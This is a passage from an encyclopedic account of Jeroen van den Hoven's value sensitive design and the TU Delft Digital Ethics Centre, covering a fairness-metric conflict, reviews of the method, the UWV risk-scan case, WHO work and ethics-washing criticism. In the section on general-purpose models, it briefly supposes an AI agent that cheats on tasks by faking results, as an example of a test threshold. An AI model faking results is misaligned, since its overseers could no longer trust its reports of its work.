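Van den Hoven argues for European technology on the grounds that values such as privacy and democracy are not protected to the same degree elsewhere. He argued that technology carries the values of its makers, so Europe will lose its own values if it keeps "blindly importing" AI from Silicon Valley, China or Russia. In 2017 he had also given an economic reason, which was that strict data protection had fostered privacy technology in Europe and customers elsewhere were starting to want it, though he cited no sales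 figures.

The argument is weakest where it infers a technology's values from its place of origin. Van den Hoven's own examples of neglected privacy, the smart meter and the national patient record, were both Dutch projects. So was the fraud detection in the childcare benefits scandal, in which widespread discrimination, partly by an AI system, brought down the government. A European buyer can also write moral specifications for an imported system and reject it if it doesn't meet them. The argument works better as a point about bargaining power, because a buyer with no other supplier cannot reject the system.

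### A conflict that design cannot remove

The city's benefits model can show where specifications stop helping. So far it has one requirement, that correct applications be about equally likely to be checked in both language groups. Two other norms sound equally reasonable. A flag should be equally reliable for both groups, so the model needs equal *precision*, the share of flagged applications that contain a mistake. It should also miss the same share of mistakes in each group.

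The numbers here are invented. Half of the first group's applications contain a mistake, perhaps because the form exists only in Dutch, compared with 20% of the second group's. The model has a precision of 80% and misses 20% of the mistakes in both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a mistake | 500 | 200 |
| Mistakes the model catches | 400 | 160 |
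| Applications it flags | 500 | 200 |
| Correct applications it flags | 100 | 40 |
| All correct applications | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A careful applicant in the first group is four times as likely to face a needless check as one in the second, and the gap of 15 points far exceeds the limit of two. Better engineering will not close it while the other two norms hold. If p is the share of applications with a mistake, then

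false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have equal precision and equal miss rates but different values of p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags a correct application.

Buijsman, Klenk and van den Hoven list four ways of handling conflicts between requirements. Designers can choose the option with the best overall score, accept one that is good enough on every value, rewrite the requirements so that they no longer conflict, or innovate. The city could innovate, in van den Hoven's broad sense, by translating the form so that the first group makes fewer mistakes, or by speeding up the checks until a false alarm hardly matters. A more capable model would not help here, and until these changes work, the city has to decide which norm to give up.

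The handbook chapter treats fairness as dependent on context. People in need have a right to benefits but not to a bank loan, so the city may have reason to worry more about wrongly delayed payments than about overlooked mistakes. The chapter also mentions a conflict with privacy, since the city must record which group each applicant belongs to in order to measure any of these rates. Artificial data about invented people might avoid this, although critics doubt that such data fully protect the real people whose records they are based on.

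### Whose values?

Van den Hoven anticipated two objections to building values into technology. The first, *moralism*, is that designers have no business doing so. The second, *relativism*, is that people hold so many different values that nobody can justify choosing some over others, and empirical research seems to find no stable set even within Europe. He answered both by saying that technology is never neutral. If designers decline to discuss values, then commercial interests, routine or bad intentions will determine the values in their products without debate.

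This is a good reply to moralism but a much weaker one to relativism, because it shows that every design will favour some values without showing which ones it should favour. Aizenberg and van den Hoven later chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared and institutionalized set of values among EU members, and they expected other cultures to choose differently. The Charter gives European designers a practical starting point, but agreement among states does not prove that its values are right.

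Noëmi Manders-Huits, whose doctorate van den Hoven supervised, made this point against value sensitive design itself. Her argument appeared as a chapter of her thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Huits, 2010), and as an article in 2011. She imagined a website that advises patients with aneurysms on treatment without revealing how it reaches its conclusions. If a survey found that many of these patients feared for their autonomy, the designers still would not know what the patients meant by autonomy, or whether they understood the system well enough to judge it. Even if the designers knew both, they would learn from the survey only what people value. Inferring directly from this what the system ought to do would commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is to derive an "ought" from an "is".

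Huits also found that the method had no clear way to identify stakeholders, to tell moral values from preferences, or to decide between values that conflict. In one urban planning project, the designers handled disagreement by letting each user choose the indicators that matched her own values. Huits wanted every design team to state which ethical theory it was using and to include a "values advocate" who would question its choices. She called the result Value-Conscious Design. Her supervisor favoured reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, but she noted that critics find this method unclear.

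Van den Hoven has since accepted much of this. The handbook chapter says that stakeholders' acceptance of a technology does not make it morally acceptable, and that designers must weigh what people say against normative theory. It recommends "mid-level" theories, such as Rawls's on justice or Philip Pettit's on freedom as the absence of domination, which are more specific than Kant's or Mill's. Under Rawls's theory, the city would look at the worst-off applicants, and under Pettit's it would make sure that applicants can challenge an official's decision. The chapter does not choose among the theories or give a rule for ranking their requirements.

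Other researchers did choose an ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes *care centered value sensitive design*, which builds on the ethics of care and uses attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness as criteria for evaluating healthcare robots. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* proposes another variant in reply to the same criticisms. Spiekermann and Winkler reject relativism outright. They rely on a philosophy in which values, rather like geometric principles, exist independently of anyone's opinion, so a chief executive who calls privacy outdated is mistaken. With several such methods available, a designer has to choose an ethical theory before choosing a method.

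### Evidence from completed projects

Two reviews looked at what researchers do when they say they are using value sensitive design. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Only 17 described a technology that researchers had developed with all three kinds of investigation. Four of those 17 projects reported repeating an investigation, although the method is supposed to rely on repetition. Three gave a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. Seven acknowledged that values might conflict, but the review found only one structured method among them for handling such conflicts.

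In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) did the same for AI and found 37 studies published up to the end of 2024. Researchers carried out all three investigations in 21 of them, but only one study reported repeating any. The step from values to requirements, which van den Hoven's program depends on, was often unclear. Many researchers wrote little more than that they had "translated" a value, and some admitted that other translations were possible. Most values came from the literature or the researchers themselves rather than from the people affected.

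Both reviews counted procedures, and the counts show that researchers seldom follow the whole method, even in projects they set up to use it. Neither review compared the finished products with similar ones that engineers had designed without the method, so the counts cannot show whether it makes technology better.

### General-purpose models

Only one of the 37 studies mentioned generative AI, so there is little direct evidence on whether the method suits models that people use for almost anything. There is reason to expect difficulty, because an engineer given the requirement "opt-in consent" knows what to build, whereas the developer of a large model trains it on data, cannot fully explain why it produces a particular output, and learns how it behaves by testing it. A requirement about the model's behaviour, at the bottom of the hierarchy, therefore becomes a test score for the model to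 reach.

Suppose a buyer turns honesty into the specification that an AI agent may cheat on its tasks, for example by faking a result, in fewer than 1% of test runs. A tester can use this specification to fail the agent, but the developer's engineers can't learn from it what to change. And if two models from the same company scored very differently, a buyer would learn little about either model from the company's values until somebody tested it.

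The other difficulty is that a value gets its meaning from a particular use, as Aizenberg and van den Hoven insist, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know most of the uses in advance. The organization that deploys the model is in a better position. A city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits can ask applicants what they need, test the model on real questions in several languages, and have an official confirm any answer that would discourage someone from applying. But it usually cannot retrain the model. If the answers remain worse in one language than in another, the city may have to accept Aizenberg and van den Hoven's last resort, which is not to use the chatbot.

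## Leading the Digital Ethics Centre, up to December 2026

The TU Delft Digital Ethics Centre offers to help organizations that deploy AI, including a benefits agency, banks and hospitals, turn values into requirements.

### The centre and its staff

The centre launched on 16 May 2022, according to TU Delft's *News & Events*. TU Delft listed preventing another childcare benefits scandal among the centre's subjects in its announcement. Van den Hoven initiated the centre, and Buijsman describes himself as a co-founder in his university profile, *Dr. S.N.R. (Stefan) Buijsman*.

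Van den Hoven, as scientific director, and Buijsman, as managing director, signed the invitation to the Delft Digital Ethics Centre's *WHO Designation Ceremony* in March 2025. Buijsman was still managing director in March 2026. TU Delft's undated *Our Team* page also lists van den Hoven as scientific director, along with a co-director, Catholijn Jonker, who works on explainable AI and negotiation. Most of the 17 core researchers on that page work on philosophical subjects such as manipulation or epistemic injustice, so affiliated colleagues and outside partners probably do much of the engineering.

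Van den Hoven has also been scientific director of the older Delft Design for Values Institute, according to Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven*. The institute and the centre share a method, but the centre does not seem to have replaced the institute, which was still announcing publications under its own name in 2025.

The Delft Digital Ethics Centre divides its theoretical research into three themes. Its researchers study methods of designing for values, including how to verify that a finished product embodies them. They also study what moral values such as fairness and accountability require, and when people can rely on information from a digital system. The third theme goes back to van den Hoven's 1998 chapter on public officials.

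In applied projects, the researchers start from a value in one sector. One question in the launch announcement was whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment. It may well not, because a rejected job applicant needs reasons she can contest, whereas a drug regulator may care more about whether other researchers can reproduce a result. Someone who knows the sector has to identify such differences, and van den Hoven told TU Delft in 2022 that the committees he chaired always included data scientists, lawyers and domain experts. Geert-Jan Houben, who led the university's AI program, added in the same interview that they had no ready-made answers.

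### The benefits agency's risk scan

One of those committees was at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. UWV set it up in early 2022 to advise, on request or on the committee's own initiative, on uses of data that affect UWV's clients. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, quoted van den Hoven, the committee's chairman, as saying he was glad, also as a citizen, that UWV was taking the matter up early. The other outside member was Sandjai Bhulai, a professor of business analytics in Amsterdam. UWV also agreed to create a PhD position at TU Delft on data ethics in social security, which gave van den Hoven's university a stake in the relationship.

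The committee was not involved early in one of UWV's systems, a "risk scan" to find people who were staying abroad without permission while drawing unemployment benefit. UWV developed the scan after the social affairs ministry told it to enforce the rules more strictly, following news reports in 2018 about benefit fraud. The members of parliament Dekker-Abdulaziz, Warmerdam and colleagues (2023) put 28 questions about the scan to the minister. The minister's answers, published in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the annex to the parliamentary record, make it possible to reconstruct what happened.

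| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | UWV starts developing the scan |
| From 2020 | UWV's data protection officer reports that its websites place cookies unlawfully |
| November 2021 | UWV orders a tool that asks visitors for consent |
| Early 2022 | UWV sets up the data ethics committee |
| May 2022 | UWV completes the national rollout of the scan |
| September 2022 | UWV asks outside lawyers whether the scan is legal |
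| November 2022 | UWV staff start a human rights assessment of the scan |
| January 2023 | The lawyers deliver draft advice |
| February 2023 | UWV stops the scan and installs the consent tool |

The scan used visitors' IP addresses, which can indicate the country someone is in. UWV had obtained these addresses from cookies that its websites placed without consent. The scan's developers did not know this until the rollout was complete, because the people working on the cookies and those working on the scan had not connected the two problems.

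In van den Hoven's terms, the value was privacy, the norm was consent and the requirement was an opt-in. UWV had already worked this out in 2021 but had difficulty implementing it. The agency gave the consent tool too little priority, found it hard to build, and did not share lessons between teams. This supports his view that designers are designing an organization as well as its software. It also suggests that a correct specification is of little use until somebody has the authority to delay a rollout that violates it.

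The ethics committee never gave finished advice on the scan. UWV's staff were to submit their human rights assessment to the committee, but they stopped work on it when UWV stopped the scan. The decisive advice came from the lawyers, who found that UWV could in principle use IP addresses as a risk indicator, but not addresses collected in this way, and that using them structurally for this purpose was disproportionate. Judging proportionality was also part of the committee's job. It is uncertain whether the committee would have reached the same conclusion in time, since an outside party had validated the scan before the rollout and UWV had checked its legality, both with favourable results.

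UWV mixed the scan's signals with a random sample of benefit recipients, which made up 30% of the cases it offered to staff, and did not tell staff which cases came from the scan. Employees made every decision themselves, after personal contact with the recipient. They judged the scan's signals worth investigating four to five times as often as the random cases, but only 460 of the 3,600 investigations that followed, or 13%, ended in a consequence such as a fine or a stopped benefit. UWV reopened those 460 cases to check whether it had obtained the data lawfully.

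The minister could not yet rule out indirect discrimination, and UWV was still examining the features the scan used. Stakeholder involvement was also missing, because UWV had failed to inform its client council properly about its risk scans beforehand. Its board apologized for this.

### What the committee changed

In September 2023, the consultancy KPMG evaluated the committee's first year at its request. UWV's *Stand van zaken en governance Commissie Data Ethiek* (2024), a note to the agency's board, summarizes the result. Everyone involved agreed that a sound ethical process mattered, and most valued the discussions. But they found the committee's purpose and scope unclear, did not know how long a review would take, and could not tell whether its advice was binding. One recommendation was that the committee translate the dilemmas it found into practical effects and possible solutions.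 This is striking because van den Hoven chaired the committee and his program promises that kind of translation.

The note lists seven systems whose ethical assessments had involved the committee, including a scan for people who may be to blame for losing their jobs and an assistant for medical reports. It omits any advice the committee gave on them and any changes their owners then made. It also lists the foreign-stay scan, although the minister had told parliament that nobody had yet put that scan's assessment before the committee, so the committee may not have advised on every system listed.

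The note proposed a firmer arrangement, in which a system's owner who disagreed with the committee would meet with it and the responsible board member. If they still disagreed, the full board would decide. UWV would also report on how owners followed up the committee's advice. The committee could then force a discussion at the top of the agency, but it could not veto a system.

Another of the seven, a scan that looks for unemployed people who may need help finding work, was still in use in February 2025, according to *Job search scan WW*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry lists a data protection assessment as the scan's impact assessment and does not mention an ethical one. The register does not show whether the committee approved the scan, changed it or had no effect on it.

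### Banks and the tax administration

Much less is known about the banks' involvement. When the centre opened, van den Hoven said it would work with them on detecting suspicious transactions in line with values such as privacy and equality. Later that year, TU Delft described him as chairing a committee for banks that were cooperating to use AI against money laundering.

He did not name the body, but the description fits Transactie Monitoring Nederland, which jointly monitored transactions for several banks. The Raad van State, the Dutch Council of State, answered an information request from a member of the public who called this monitoring a tolerated "dragnet" and said it ended in mid-July 2024. The requester did not connect its end with any ethical advice. A system can stop for legal, financial or political reasons, so its closure is not evidence that an ethics committee influenced it.

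In March 2023 van den Hoven also joined a new Ministry of Finance committee on risk models and algorithms, according to TU Delft's *News & Events*. The committee advises the tax and customs administrations and the Benefits Agency, so its work covers the part of government where the childcare benefits scandal arose. His appointment shows that the ministry wanted his advice, but only a record of models that officials changed or withdrew would show that they acted on it.

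### The World Health Organization

The centre's largest role outside the Netherlands is in health care. It held a workshop on medical AI with the World Health Organization (WHO) in Delft in November 2022, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first WHO collaborating centre on AI for health governance. WHO, quoted in MLO's *WHO partnership for AI ethics* (2025), says the centre is to research priority topics, contribute expertise to WHO's guidelines and policies, and help run regional and national workshops.

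ICT&health's *TU Delft to advise WHO on deployment of AI in healthcare* explains why WHO might want a group of philosophers who focus on design. Hospitals have yet to put existing international guidelines on ethical AI in medicine into practice. The centre's partners for this work include Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and the software company SAS, and Buijsman leads a joint research centre on responsible AI in health care with two colleagues from Rotterdam.

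On 29 January 2026, the centre held an online workshop on AI and mental health with more than 30 experts. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes the concern behind it. Many people, especially young people, turn to generative AI for emotional support, although nobody designed or tested these tools for that purpose. The participants made three recommendations:

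- Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of tools that are not meant for mental health.
- Impact assessments and monitoring should cover mental health, from short-term clinical measures to long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
- Developers of tools for mental health support should design them together with mental health experts and people with lived experience, including young people.

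The first recommendation covers the general-purpose models that fit van den Hoven's method least well. The second identifies something to measure, but a specification would also need a measurement method and a threshold. For example, a regulator might require that a chatbot refer the user to a local crisis line in at least 99 of 100 test conversations in which someone describes a plan for suicide. Before anyone could write such a requirement, clinicians would have to agree on which conversations call for a referral and where the person should go. Caroline Figueroa of TU Delft told the workshop that both a system of accountability and agreement on crisis referral were urgently needed.

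WHO has since begun to form a consortium of such centres from all six of its regions, and candidate members met in Delft from 17 to 19 March 2026 to agree on priorities. This gives the Delft researchers a way to reach health ministries that they would not have on their own. So far it has produced advice and a network, and WHO's account of the workshop includes no example of a chatbot or hospital system being changed as a result.

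### Training engineers

Van den Hoven expects much of the change to come from graduates. In the 2022 interview, he said that Delft had led for twenty years in combining ethics with engineering. He called the aim "comprehensive engineering" and said that developers of self-driving cars need to know about psychology, insurance and vehicle inspections as well as sensors. Houben said that students at every level work on real problems. Van den Hoven found that they learned this way of thinking surprisingly quickly, partly because they already knew about the criticism of large technology companies.

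These are the impressions of two people who help run the education they describe. It is plausible that students quickly pick up the vocabulary of values, but that is a weak test of the training. The developers at UWV could have known all about consent without knowing where their IP addresses came from. A better test would give graduates with and without this training the same flawed specification and count how many find the flaw. Researchers would also have to follow the graduates into their jobs, where a manager may not want to hear about such flaws.

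### Working inside institutions

Some critics doubt that anyone can make such systems ethical from within. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that ethical use of generative AI is impossible. The blog post *‘Ethisch gebruik van generatieve AI is onmogelijk’, zegt hoogleraar Iris van Rooij* (Meeuwsen, 2026) quotes her appeal to a rule from systems theory: "The purpose of a system is what it does." She wants people to ignore what AI companies promise and look at what they make possible. Her examples include automated warfare, surveillance and sexual images of women and children.

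Van Rooij's remarks are about AI companies and do not name van den Hoven. But her rule, if applied to ethics committees, leads to the charge of *ethics washing*, that such bodies make harmful systems look respectable without changing them. The centre also works in one of the areas she mentions. It organized the academic program of a 2023 conference on responsible military AI.

The UWV case partly supports the charge. In April 2022 the agency presented its ethics guidelines, planned algorithm register and new committee as going further than the law required. At the time, its websites were breaking the law, and its data protection officer had been reporting this since 2020. Nothing indicates that UWV set up the committee to hide the problem, but a client who read about the committee that spring would have trusted the agency's use of data more than it deserved.

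Van den Hoven's own explanation of his work is open to the same suspicion. He said that an institution needs a process by which it can prove, if something goes wrong, that it had taken the relevant considerations and laws into account, and a cynical manager could want the same thing. But he also said the process should allow the institution to make adjustments in time, which benefits the people whose data it uses. He thinks that digitization is under way regardless, and an agency with more than a million clients will go on using data whether or not philosophers sit on its committees. In his view, values such as privacy and democracy will therefore keep their place only if somebody works to build them in.

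Meeuwsen does not disagree with van Rooij but finds her comparison too easy, points out that the same models also help people in education and science, and wonders whether one can have the benefits without the harms. That is hard to answer for a general-purpose model, but an agency's risk scan has one purpose and one owner, who can switch it off, so an internal adviser has a real chance of preventing harm. Van den Hoven's committee could have prevented harm only if it had seen the foreign-stay scan before May 2022 and UWV's board had been willing to stop it.
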